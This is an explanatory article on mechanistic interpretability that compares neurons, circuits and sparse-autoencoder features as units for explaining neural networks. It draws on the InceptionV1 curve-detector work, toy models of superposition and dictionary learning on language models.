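# Neurons, circuits and learned features as units for explaining neural networks

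## What a neuron is, and why one neuron may not be the right unit

A trained neural network is a long sequence of multiplications and additions. Training sets the constants (the weights), and no programmer decides what the intermediate results stand for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out. They look for parts of the network that a person can understand, and try to work out from those parts what the whole network computes.

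Explaining a neural network in terms of its parts requires first choosing the parts. The obvious candidate is the neuron, the smallest unit that the network's designers built in. But many neurons respond to things that seem to have nothing in common (one neuron in a well-known image classifier responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars), so researchers proposed larger units, first circuits of connected neurons and later patterns of activation across many neurons. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, reopened the question with an essay arguing that most single neurons are readable after all, which thezvi quotes at length in *I Can See Everything*.

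### Neurons, layers and the inside of a transformer

A neuron receives a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), or for short h = f(w·x + b)

The sum w·x, the dot product, is large when the input resembles the pattern in the weights and negative when the input is closer to the opposite pattern. A common choice for f is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With weights (2, −1) and b = −1, the input (3, 1) gives 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, while the input (1, 3) gives −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. The result h is the neuron's activation on that input.

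A layer is a set of neurons that all receive the same input, each with its own weights. Their activations, listed in a fixed order, form the layer's activation vector. A layer of 1,000 neurons thus maps each input to a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space.

Current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the neurons sit in a particular place. The model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one, the residual stream. Every layer adds something to that list. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer i is

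r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where a is the contribution of the attention block, which moves information between tokens, and m is the contribution of the MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron"), which works on each token separately. The MLP layer reads the stream, computes the activations of a much larger set of hidden units, and then projects them back down to the width of the stream. Those hidden units are the neurons of a language model. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 4,096 numbers per token in its residual stream and 14,336 neurons in each of 32 MLP layers, or 458,752 neurons altogether. Each neuron has an output vector d, and the MLP layer's contribution is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation: m = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … .

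Usage varies. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the units that interpretability researchers work with, also applies the word "neuron" to the individual numbers in a layer's output. The reason for limiting the word to hidden units will become clear after the discussion of directions.

Llama and many other recent models use a gated neuron in place of the plain one. It has two sets of input weights, g and u, and multiplies their results:

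h = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), with SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This arrangement is called SwiGLU. SiLU is a smoothed ReLU. SiLU(z) is close to z for large positive z, close to 0 for large negative z, and never below about −0.28. So the first factor, SiLU(g·x), acts as a gate that is either open or nearly shut, while the second, u·x, can take either sign. If g·x = 2, the gate gives about 1.76, so the activation is about 5.3 when u·x = 3 and about −5.3 when u·x = −3.

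A gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and because the activation multiplies the neuron's output vector, the two signs push the residual stream in opposite directions. The inputs that make the activation positive may have little in common with those that make it negative, so researchers often treat the two sides as separate units, called the neuron's poles. A plain ReLU neuron has only a positive pole. Arora and colleagues label each pole by its sign, so "L23/N8079-" is the negative pole of neuron 8079 in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its automatically written description concerns the word "is" in statements about state capitals.

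### Directions in activation space

A direction in activation space is a list of weights v, one for each neuron in the layer, scaled so that their squares sum to 1. The component of an activation vector h along that direction is the dot product v·h. A single neuron is the direction in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0, and any other direction mixes several neurons.

The idea that directions carry meaning is older than transformers. Word embeddings give every word a vector, and subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen", as though one direction stood for gender. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) generalise this into a hypothesis about neural networks. Each feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, has its own direction Wᵢ, and when several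 features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation vector is the weighted sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … . They are less sure what should count as a feature. Defining a feature as anything a person can name would exclude properties that people have not discovered yet, and defining it as any function of the input would include arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. They settle, loosely, on a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular, and it makes the neuron the standard even for features that no actual neuron isolates.

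There is no reason to expect features to line up with individual coordinates of the residual stream. One could rotate the whole stream and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and the model would behave identically even though every coordinate would mean something different. The hidden units of an MLP layer can't be rotated this way without changing the result, because the function f acts on each of them separately. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of coordinates a privileged basis, and they use the word "neuron" only for coordinates in a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes training more likely to align features with neurons, but whether it does so has to be tested by experiment.

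Directions are harder to search than neurons, however. A researcher can go through a layer's neurons one by one because their number is finite, but the layer has infinitely many directions. As Mueller and colleagues point out, finding the useful ones requires an extra tool, such as a classifier or an autoencoder, that is not part of the network.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

Neurons commonly respond to several things that appear unrelated, which is called polysemanticity. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that some neurons in image models map cleanly to features, but that this seemed rare in large language models. Shafran, Geiger and Geva write in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* that findings like these moved the field from single neurons towards directions.

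Superposition is one explanation for why some neurons take part in several features. It is the hypothesis that the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. With fewer neurons than features, some neurons would have to take part in more than one.

People in the field often conflate polysemanticity with superposition, but polysemanticity can arise without superposition. Take two features and two neurons, with the features at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Neuron 1 has an activation of 0.71 for either feature, so it is polysemantic. The features are not in superposition, because their directions are perpendicular and rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that the architecture fixes the coordinate axes, training determines the feature directions,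 and the two need not match. A neuron might also track one concept for which the observer has no word, or the network might encode something in a way that directions do not capture.

The explanations call for different remedies. If the features are merely rotated, a better set of axes, equal in number to the neurons, is enough. Superposition requires more directions than there are neurons, so no set of axes is enough. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a list of directions from recorded activations, is meant to supply them. If the neuron has one meaning that nobody recognised, it needs a better description. In the essay passages that thezvi quotes, Cammarata attributes the polysemanticity of the early, much-studied models to several ordinary and mostly fixable problems and denies that superposition was the cause.

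### Three features in two neurons

The smallest interesting case of superposition has three features, A, B and C, and two neurons. If the features matter equally and occur equally often, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, for example with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). The first number in each pair is neuron 1's activation when only that feature is active, at strength 1, and the second is neuron 2's. The table also gives the readings along the three feature directions.

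| Active | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Along A | Along B | Along C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A value of −0.5 on neuron 1 could mean B or C, and a value of 0 on neuron 2 could mean A or no feature. Both neurons respond to more than one feature, and neither alone is enough to identify which of the three is present.

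The readings along the feature directions show which feature is active. When only one is active, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5. These negative readings are interference, the effect of one feature on the readings for others. In this case, applying a ReLU to the readings sets the negative ones to 0 and leaves the 1 unchanged, so the original feature is recovered exactly.

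The scheme begins to fail when two features are active. If A and B are both active, the readout for each is 0.5, so the right features are recovered, but at half strength. If all three are active, their vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as when no features are active.

The packing reduces error when features are rare enough that they seldom occur together, but increases it when they are common. Suppose each feature is on, at strength 1, in a tenth of inputs, independently of the others. Of the inputs with any feature, about 90 per cent have exactly one. The alternative to packing is to give A and B a neuron each and drop C, guessing its average value every time. That guess gives a mean squared error of 0.09, while the triangle, which is wrong only when features occur together, gives about 0.017. If each feature is instead on half of the time, dropping C gives an error of 0.25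 and the triangle gives 0.56.

Elhage and colleagues found that training produces the same trade-off. They built small networks that compress a list of artificial features, x, into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and rebuild it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each feature is zero with a set probability, its sparsity, and training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt list, weighted by each feature's importance. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and did not store the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four features, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon.

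They describe the outcome as a balance between the feature benefit, which is the drop in error from each additional feature, and interference, which is the error added by each overlap. In a purely linear network, interference always outweighs the benefit of storing more features than there are dimensions. The ReLU changes this. When only one feature is active, the ReLU sets negative interference to zero, so it adds no error, and a slightly negative b can cancel small positive interference as well. Sparsity makes this one-feature case the usual one.

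Real layers have far more dimensions than a plane. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n, so each overlap can be small. Language also has many rare features. Elhage and colleagues give the example of people with a modest public presence, such as themselves, whom language models have learned about even though they presumably appear in fewer than one token in a million. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions that overlap less with others.

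The hidden units in this basic model are not strictly neurons, since they have no activation function f and one could rotate the hidden space without changing the model's output. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, many units came to represent a single feature each. More units became polysemantic as the features became sparser, and both kinds could occur in the same network. Another network learned to compute the absolute values of 100 sparse features with only 40 neurons, so networks can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. Many of its neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for some secondary features. Such a neuron seems to represent only its main feature if one examines just its strongest activations, because the secondary features appear at weaker activations.

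The toy networks also tended to place features at right angles if they occur together, and to let them interfere if they never do. If real networks do the same, features that share a neuron should often have little in common.

Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of the toy model's behavior carries over to real models, and they were more confident that superposition exists than that it has the same tidy geometry there. Their strongest argument about real models is that the toy results agree with earlier observations of real neurons. This is some support, but rotated features would also produce polysemantic neurons, so the agreement does not show that superposition is the cause. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study connections that exist between features only because the features share space. They regard these connections as a central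 obstacle to going from explaining one example to explaining the model in general.

### Four tests of a unit

A neuron, a pole, a direction and a circuit are all possible units, and it would be easy to prefer whichever gives the most pleasing pictures. What one wants from a unit is that it recovers functional structure, that is, that it corresponds to something the network computes with. Four tests bear on this:

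1. A person can describe the unit briefly.
2. The description predicts when the unit is active.
3. Changing the unit changes the network's behaviour in the way the description predicts.
4. The units together account for most of the computation.

The first test relies on judgement and is weak on its own, because a short label is easy to write for anything. The second makes it more rigorous. For the Llama descriptions that Arora and colleagues use, a language model wrote 20 candidates for each neuron, a second model tried to predict the neuron's activations from each candidate alone, and the candidate with the best predictions became the description. A fair version of this test has to include weak activations and inputs that don't activate the neuron, because a neuron that responds to several unrelated things can appear to respond to only one when its activation is strongest.

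A unit can pass both tests and still have no effect on the output, because its activation may only correlate with a property of the input. The third test therefore requires intervention. In an ablation, the researcher replaces the unit's value with a fixed one, such as zero or the unit's average over many inputs, then runs the network again and measures the change in some output. Zero is simpler, but it may put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Mueller and colleagues define the change, called the indirect effect, as the output measure with the unit at its natural value minus the measure with the unit at the substituted value. Researchers can also scale a unit up or down, which they call steering. When Arora and colleagues scaled the state-capital pole described above, changing that one unit switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in a majority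 of their examples.

Ablating 458,752 neurons one at a time means 458,752 runs for every input, so in practice researchers often begin with attribution, an estimate of how much each unit contributed. The usual recipe starts from two inputs that differ in one respect, for instance "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". It multiplies the difference in the unit's activation between the two by the gradient, the rate at which the output measure changes when the unit changes slightly:

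attribution = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

One backward pass gives the gradients for all units. But a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and switching a unit off is a large change. Some methods therefore average the gradient over several steps between the unit's normal and switched-off activations, which takes more passes. Attribution is good for shortlisting units, which researchers can then check by ablation.

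For the fourth test researchers turn ablation round: they keep the proposed circuit and ablate everything else. Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour survives:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m(nothing) is the output measure with every unit ablated. Suppose the full model scores "are" 4 points above "is", the fully ablated model scores them equally, and the circuit alone gives a gap of 3.2 points. The circuit's faithfulness is then 3.2/4 = 0.8. Arora and colleagues also measure completeness by ablating the circuit and keeping the rest. If the circuit contains everything that matters, almost none of the behaviour should remain.

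The triangle shows how the fourth test can fail where the others succeed. As long as only one feature is active at a time, the positive pole of neuron 1 responds only to A, the positive pole of neuron 2 only to B, and the negative pole of neuron 2 only to C. Each of these three poles has a short description that predicts it perfectly. The negative pole of neuron 1 responds to both B and C. Ablating just that pole lowers the reading along B from 1 to 0.75, and does the same for C, so a quarter of the signal for each of these features runs through a pole that no single feature describes. Even the three clean poles depend partly on the triangle's orientation. If the triangle is turned by 15 degrees, no pole responds only to B.

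All the neurons in a layer together reproduce it exactly, because they make up the layer, but it is uncertain how much of the layer's computation passes through neurons that anyone can describe. A learned list of directions usually reproduces the layer only approximately, so it misses some of the computation even if every direction on the list can be described.

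## Circuits of neurons: the curve detectors and how they are built

Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to find out how much of a single network people can describe by going through it neuron by neuron. They studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to tackle. From March 2020, the online journal Distill published their findings as Circuits, a "thread" of short articles that it labelled early-stage exploratory research.

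In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of conference slides, Olah compared explaining a neural network to reading a program full of lines such as "is_curve = ???" and "is_car = ???". Filling in the missing parts means first working out what every neuron responds to, and then reading the weights that connect the neurons. The neurons come first because a weight can't be interpreted until one knows what the neurons at both ends respond to.

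### Three claims

The thread opened with an essay, *Zoom In* by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), which makes three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions in activation space, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, and researchers can study and understand these rigorously too.
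3. Analogous features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks (universality).

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" calls its claims speculative and compares them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. "Zoom In" argues that it is useful to state a strong version of an idea even at the risk of being wrong.

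The first claim is about directions, but the researchers mostly studied single neurons. After thousands of hours of this work, they believed that the typical neuron was understandable, though another direction sometimes served better. They define a circuit as a subgraph of the network whose nodes are neurons or directions and whose edges are the weights between them. For two neurons in adjacent layers, the edge is one entry of the weight matrix W. For a direction u in one layer and a direction v in the next, it is uWvᵀ, a weighted sum of many entries. A circuit is therefore a larger unit made of neurons or directions, and it can be understood only as well as they are.

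Many researchers doubted that networks had meaningful parts. Some thought image classifiers respond mainly to texture, and others thought people had misread the neurons that looked meaningful. Curves made a good test case because they fall between simple features like edges, which almost everyone agreed networks detect, and complex ones like ears and faces, which researchers disagreed about.

### Do the neurons detect curves?

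InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image and produces a grid of activations, one per position. It was trained to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and not specifically to detect curves. Yet ten neurons in its fifth layer, mixed3b (3b for short), appear to detect them. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels in its own preferred orientation. The researchers studied neuron 379, written 3b:379, the most.

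A neuron that responds to pictures of curves may not be a curve detector. It might respond to clocks, which have round rims, or to any line at the right angle. It might also have a second, unrelated function that shows only when its activation is weak. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments against such possibilities, four about the neuron's responses and three about its connections.

Feature visualization adjusts an image step by step to make a neuron's activation as high as possible. For the curve neurons, the result was a curve every time, even when the researchers added a term that rewards variety among the images. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the activation, so the curves themselves excite the neuron, rather than something that tends to appear alongside them. The result also makes it unlikely that some other kind of image excites the neuron equally strongly.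 But it covers only the strongest activations, and in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the secondary features appeared at weaker ones.

3b:379 fires (has an activation above zero) on about 11 per cent of ImageNet photographs. The ReLU outputs zero for all the others, so the researchers also looked at the sum before the ReLU. The highest values came from curves like the one in the feature visualization, and weakly positive values came from curves that were too flat, slightly rotated or otherwise imperfect. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines and images with no arc. The most negative values came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away. The response falls gradually as the image becomes less like the preferred curve, which fits a curve detector better than a neuron with an unrelated second function.

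Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The labels separated cleanly by activation. However, strong activations are so rare that most of the neuron's firing is weak, and many of the images that activated it weakly were ones he had labelled as unrelated. To judge how much these weak activations matter, the researchers multiplied each activation level by its frequency, so that an activation of 500 that occurs once in 1,000 cases counts as much as an activation of 5 that occurs once in 10. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's output.

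The researchers attributed the remainder to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. The sum that feeds 3b:379 is linear in the previous layer's activations, so multiplying each activation by its weight gives its exact contribution to the sum. Pictures of these contributions gave the researchers' explanation some support, revealing faint curves in many of the images where Cammarata had seen none. They also showed that clocks, which are common among the images that activate the neuron most strongly, excite it through their curves. Even so, 45 per cent is a large remainder, and I think a sceptic could fairly question it before anything else.

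Drawings allow finer control than photographs, so the researchers rendered curves of every orientation and a range of curvatures. The best of these raised the neurons' activations up to 24 standard deviations above average. Colour, brightness and whether the shape was filled in made little difference. Corners excited the neurons less than curves did, and the response grew as the researchers rounded a corner into an arc, so the neurons don't respond to just any shape at the right orientation. Straight edges in a narrow band of orientations produced a partial response, perhaps because an edge is a curve of infinite radius. One weakness was that barely visible changes to a drawing could move the activation by several standard deviations.

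The last of these four arguments concerns the whole family of ten curve neurons. When the researchers rotated a photograph that excites one of them, that neuron's activation fell and its neighbour's rose, which shows that the ten neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing. They cover the circle unevenly, though, leaving two wide gaps and some smaller ones. Neurons that respond to curves in two orientations help to fill these gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found further curve detectors in the gaps. These were not apparent from individual neurons, so even the family that researchers know best is incomplete if one counts only neurons.

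An unexpected response does not always mean that a neuron detects a second feature. Neuron 4a:406, one layer later, looks like a detector for upward-facing curves that also responds at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. Its responses make more sense if it is described as a detector of tilted circles rather than of curves.

These tests establish that curves cause the neurons to fire and that each neuron responds to its own orientation. As Olah and colleagues acknowledged, they don't rule out a second cause of firing that is rare or weak. Looking at more images can make such a cause less likely, but examining the neurons' connections is a different kind of check.

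### From edges to curves

In a convolutional network, the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, with one weight for each relative position. In a 5 × 5 grid, the centre weight applies to the earlier neuron's activation at the same place in the image, and the other 24 apply to its activations nearby. A positive weight excites the later neuron and a negative weight inhibits it. To make the grids readable, the researchers label each neuron with its feature visualization. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare these pictures to the variable names an engineer assigns when reverse-engineering a compiled program.

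The curve circuit begins with Gabor filters, simple detectors of light-dark edges at a particular angle, which most image networks learn in their first layer. These feed rough line detectors, which feed better line detectors and early curve detectors. The line and early curve detectors then feed the curve neurons in layer 3b. At each step, a neuron has positive weights from detectors of simpler shapes that lie along the tangent of its own shape. A curve neuron therefore detects a long arc as a row of short lines and shallow curves, each tilted a little more than the last.

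Other inputs help the detectors respond regardless of colour. Certain early neurons respond to a change from one hue to its opposite in a given direction. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that a line detector receives positive weights from neurons that detect colour changes across the line, whatever the hues, and negative weights from those that detect colour changes along it. The line detector therefore responds more strongly when the two sides of a line differ in colour, whichever colours they are.

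The clearest part of the circuit connects the early curve detectors of layer 3a to the full ones of 3b. If the two neurons prefer the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid trace the curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. If they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. If the orientations are similar but not identical, the positive weights are often stronger at the end of the curve where their preferred curves line up better.

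The inhibition may explain why the early detectors respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, which the researchers call echoes, while the detectors in 3b do not. Suppose an early detector has an activation of 1 for its preferred curve and 0.3 for the opposite one, and a later detector adds the activation of the early detector with its own orientation and subtracts that of the opposite one. For the preferred curve, the later detector computes 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. For the opposite curve, it computes 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, which the ReLU turns into 0. With excitation alone, the echo of 0.3 would have passed through. The numbers are invented, but the real weights have the same signs.

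For a curve neuron turned by 90 degrees, the whole arrangement turns with it. A different early detector supplies the excitation, a different one supplies the inhibition, and the arc of weights in each grid rotates. Olah and colleagues call this equivariance, from the mathematical property

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is an image patch, f(x) is the list of the ten curve activations, and g is a rotation. Rotating the patch and then computing the activations gives the same result as computing them first and then moving each one along to the neuron for the new orientation. The property holds only approximately in InceptionV1, partly because the orientations are unevenly spaced. In the weights it takes the form

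W(a→b) = W(T(a)→T(b))

where T replaces a neuron with its rotated counterpart, and the grid of weights turns accordingly. The connection depends on how the two neurons are oriented relative to each other, so a researcher who understands one curve neuron's inputs largely understands the other nine. Since line detectors and other earlier families have the same symmetry, the saving is about fifty-fold over the whole circuit.

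Some of this tidiness is due to selection. Olah and colleagues illustrate the rotation with four curve detectors that they picked for their clean weights and even spacing. Each neuron also has a long tail of small weights to which nobody has assigned a role, and Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much these weights matter. Voss and colleagues also do not always read the raw weights. InceptionV1 often passes its activations through a narrow layer before the next wide one, and they skip the narrow layer by multiplying together the weights on both sides of it, which ignores a ReLU. This can be misleading, because some boundary detectors respond both to a change from fine to coarse texture and to the reverse. In the multiplied weights the two cases cancel, so fine texture appears to have no influence, although it excites the detector in one context and inhibits it in the other.

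The method has also worked on a feature nobody had thought to look for. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth, blurry texture on the other, which is useful for finding the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background. Like curve detectors, they come in rotated copies. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, most of the weights into one such neuron fall into two groups, one of which excites on the left and inhibits on the right. Voss and colleagues found that two combinations of earlier neurons, one for high frequencies and one for low, account for much of the input to six of these detectors. The method's success on an unexpected feature gives some reason to doubt that researchers see curves in the weights just because they expect to.

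### A curve detector made by hand

If people understand the algorithm, they should be able to write it themselves. Olah set the weights of a small network by hand, without copying them from InceptionV1, and Cammarata extended it. The extended network has about 50,000 parameters and follows the same sequence as InceptionV1, from edges to lines to curves. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested the network's curve neurons on drawn curves and reported that they approximate InceptionV1's across a range of radii and orientations.

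The imitation cannot handle the variety of colours and textures that the natural neurons tolerate, so it reproduces the geometry but lacks part of what makes the detectors work on photographs. The experiment establishes that the algorithm read from the weights is enough to produce neurons tuned to curves, but it cannot show that the many small weights in InceptionV1 do nothing else. Testing that would require deleting those weights from the original and seeing what changes, as in the faithfulness test.

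The researchers expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it, and the family contains only ten of some 10,000 neurons. They say, however, that the basic function of a family is usually visible at a glance, and that they needed the months for the details. Some details are still unexplained. For example, the curve neurons also respond to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the spokes of a wheel, and none of the several proposed explanations is clearly favoured.

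### What the connections add

A neuron's responses show what it reacts to but not the mechanism, and different mechanisms can produce very similar responses. For example, some neurons in a later part of InceptionV1 respond to dog heads facing in any direction. The weights show that, over three layers, one set of neurons handles heads facing left and a mirrored set handles heads facing right. Each set inhibits the other, and a final neuron receives excitation from both. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases". The weights also depend on position, so neurons for a head with a neck receive excitation from heads only on the correct side. The final neuron's responses alone would not rule out a simpler mechanism that matches eyes, fur and snouts in any arrangement.

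A neuron's connections are also evidence about what it detects. If 3b:379 were a clock detector, it would be strange for it to receive its input from lines and shallow curves along an arc, and for later detectors of circles, spirals and curved surfaces to use its output. Someone who understands a circuit should also be able to predict what will happen when a weight changes. Olah and colleagues saw this as the main scientific advantage of circuits, because statements about a few neurons and their weights are narrow enough to be clearly wrong. But such statements cover very little of what the model does.

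Whether studying InceptionV1's circuits helps explain other networks depends on universality, the claim that different networks learn similar features and circuits. "Zoom In" gives only anecdotal evidence for it. Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors also appear in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, and in models trained to recognise places instead of objects. A proper test would trace the same features through several layers of several models and compare the weights between them. Comparing responses alone is not enough, because the responses of a fur texture detector and a dog body detector would also correlate.

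Two other results support universality, at least for curves. Olah and colleagues trained a network in which half of the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified images very poorly, but one family it learned was a set of curve detectors, as one would expect if the rotated copies in InceptionV1 are a natural solution to the task. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, examined single units of an image classifier the way physiologists examine brain cells. Many units had tuning for curved boundaries that approached that of neurons in V4, a mid-level visual area of the primate brain. Neither result is evidence about the more abstract features in later layers or about circuits in language models, which later researchers built mostly from learned features.

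### The cat-and-car neuron and the car circuit

Interpreting a weight requires a label for the neuron at each end, and some neurons were hard to label. The best known, 4e:55 in a later layer of InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues considered whether cars and cats shared some subtle property and concluded that they did not. Feature visualization produced eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no pattern common to all of them.

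Such neurons are a bigger problem for interpreting a circuit than for cataloguing neurons. A catalogue can list three meanings for 4e:55, but each of its connections has only one weight, which applies to all three. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight covers 25 possible relations, and no one can examine them separately. Suppose 4e:55 excites a later neuron for vehicles. That makes sense for the fronts of cars, but cat faces will also excite the vehicle neuron unless some other connection cancels the effect. A researcher therefore has to find the other relevant connections to interpret this weight.

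A second case suggested that the mixing was not an accident. Layer mixed4c has a neuron that detects cars, and its wiring is as easy to understand as that of the curve neurons. Window detectors excite it in the upper part of its field, and wheel detectors excite it in the lower part. Its output then spreads over a number of neurons in the next layer that seem to be mainly dog detectors, rather than feeding another car neuron as one would expect. Olah and colleagues named this superposition, two years before the toy models gave the term a mathematical form.

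The network had a neuron for cars alone and only then mixed the car signal with others. This suggests that the mixing did not happen because cars and dogs were hard to tell apart or because the network's calculations for them were entangled. Olah and colleagues believed that mixing the signals saves neurons for more important tasks and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

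A simplified example shows how a later layer could recover the car. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 for terriers, another for poodles, and both for cars. A later neuron that computes ReLU(terrier + poodle − 1) outputs 1 for a car and 0 for either dog alone, so two neurons carry three features. But it also outputs 1 for a photograph of a terrier next to a poodle, so the network would wrongly detect a car.

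The car circuit is better evidence for superposition than 4e:55, because a neuron with several meanings could also result from features that are merely rotated relative to the neurons. But it is only one circuit, and although the researchers explain the pattern as a way to save neurons, they did not measure any saving. If they are right, studying each dog neuron more closely would not reveal the car, because it exists in that layer only as a combination of neurons. A researcher who described each neuron by its main function would lose track of the car between one layer and the next.

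This is why the first claim of *Zoom In* is about directions, not just neurons. Olah and colleagues hoped either to "unfold" a trained network into one whose neurons each had a single meaning, or to train networks that did not mix meanings in the first place. Voss and colleagues took a more modest approach and summarised a neuron's many input weights as a few combinations of earlier neurons. This worked well for the high-low frequency detectors, but the combinations could also have several meanings, and they no longer lined up with the units to which the network applies its ReLU. Each neuron or family also had its own set of combinations, which made it hard to assemble the results into a picture of the whole model. A single list of directions for an entire layer would avoid that last problem. Gorton used sparse autoencoders to obtain such lists for InceptionV1, and some of the neurons with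 several meanings separated into simpler parts.

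## Activation patterns found by dictionary learning

A group at Anthropic that included Olah later tried both remedies from *Zoom In* on language models. They tried to train models whose neurons had single meanings, and they tried to unfold models that were already trained. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports that training did not produce such neurons, but that the group could break a trained layer down into directions that are much easier to describe than its neurons. A learned feature is one of these directions, together with its strength on each input.

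Bricken and colleagues first tried training networks in which very few neurons could be active at once, in the extreme case only one. That leaves no room for superposition, yet the neurons still responded to unrelated things. To see why, suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and its text comes in four equally common kinds (French, code, poetry and law), each with its own correct next token. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. If the neuron fires only for French, the model can predict the French token with certainty but must split its prediction evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both French and code, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours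 a neuron that responds to two unrelated kinds of text. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture would not be enough, and turned to decomposing the activations of trained networks.

### The sparse autoencoder

Dictionary learning starts from a large collection of activation vectors and looks for a list of directions, the dictionary, such that each vector is close to a weighted sum of just a few of them. Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network with one hidden layer. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a list of strengths, and its decoder turns the strengths back into an activation vector:

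f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Df + c

For a layer of n neurons and a dictionary of m elements, the symbols have these meanings:

- x is the layer's activation vector for one token (h in the earlier formulas), and x̂ is the rebuilt version.
- f is the list of m strengths. The ReLU keeps them from being negative, and on any one token most of them should be zero.
- E is the encoder matrix. Its row i holds the weights that determine the strength of element i.
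- D is the decoder matrix. Its column i is the direction dᵢ of element i, with length 1.
- b and c are learned constants. The autoencoder subtracts c before encoding and adds it back after decoding.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise the average over many tokens of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term, the reconstruction loss, is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, whose weight λ is a constant the researchers choose. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with more elements than neurons could copy its input and learn nothing about it. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer.

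In the triangle of three features in two neurons, x is (−0.5, 0.87) when only B is active. A dictionary that contains B's direction rebuilds x with one element at strength 1, for a penalty of λ. A dictionary made of each neuron's positive and negative directions needs two elements, at strengths 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37λ. If inputs usually contain one feature at a time, the penalty favours the feature directions over the neurons.

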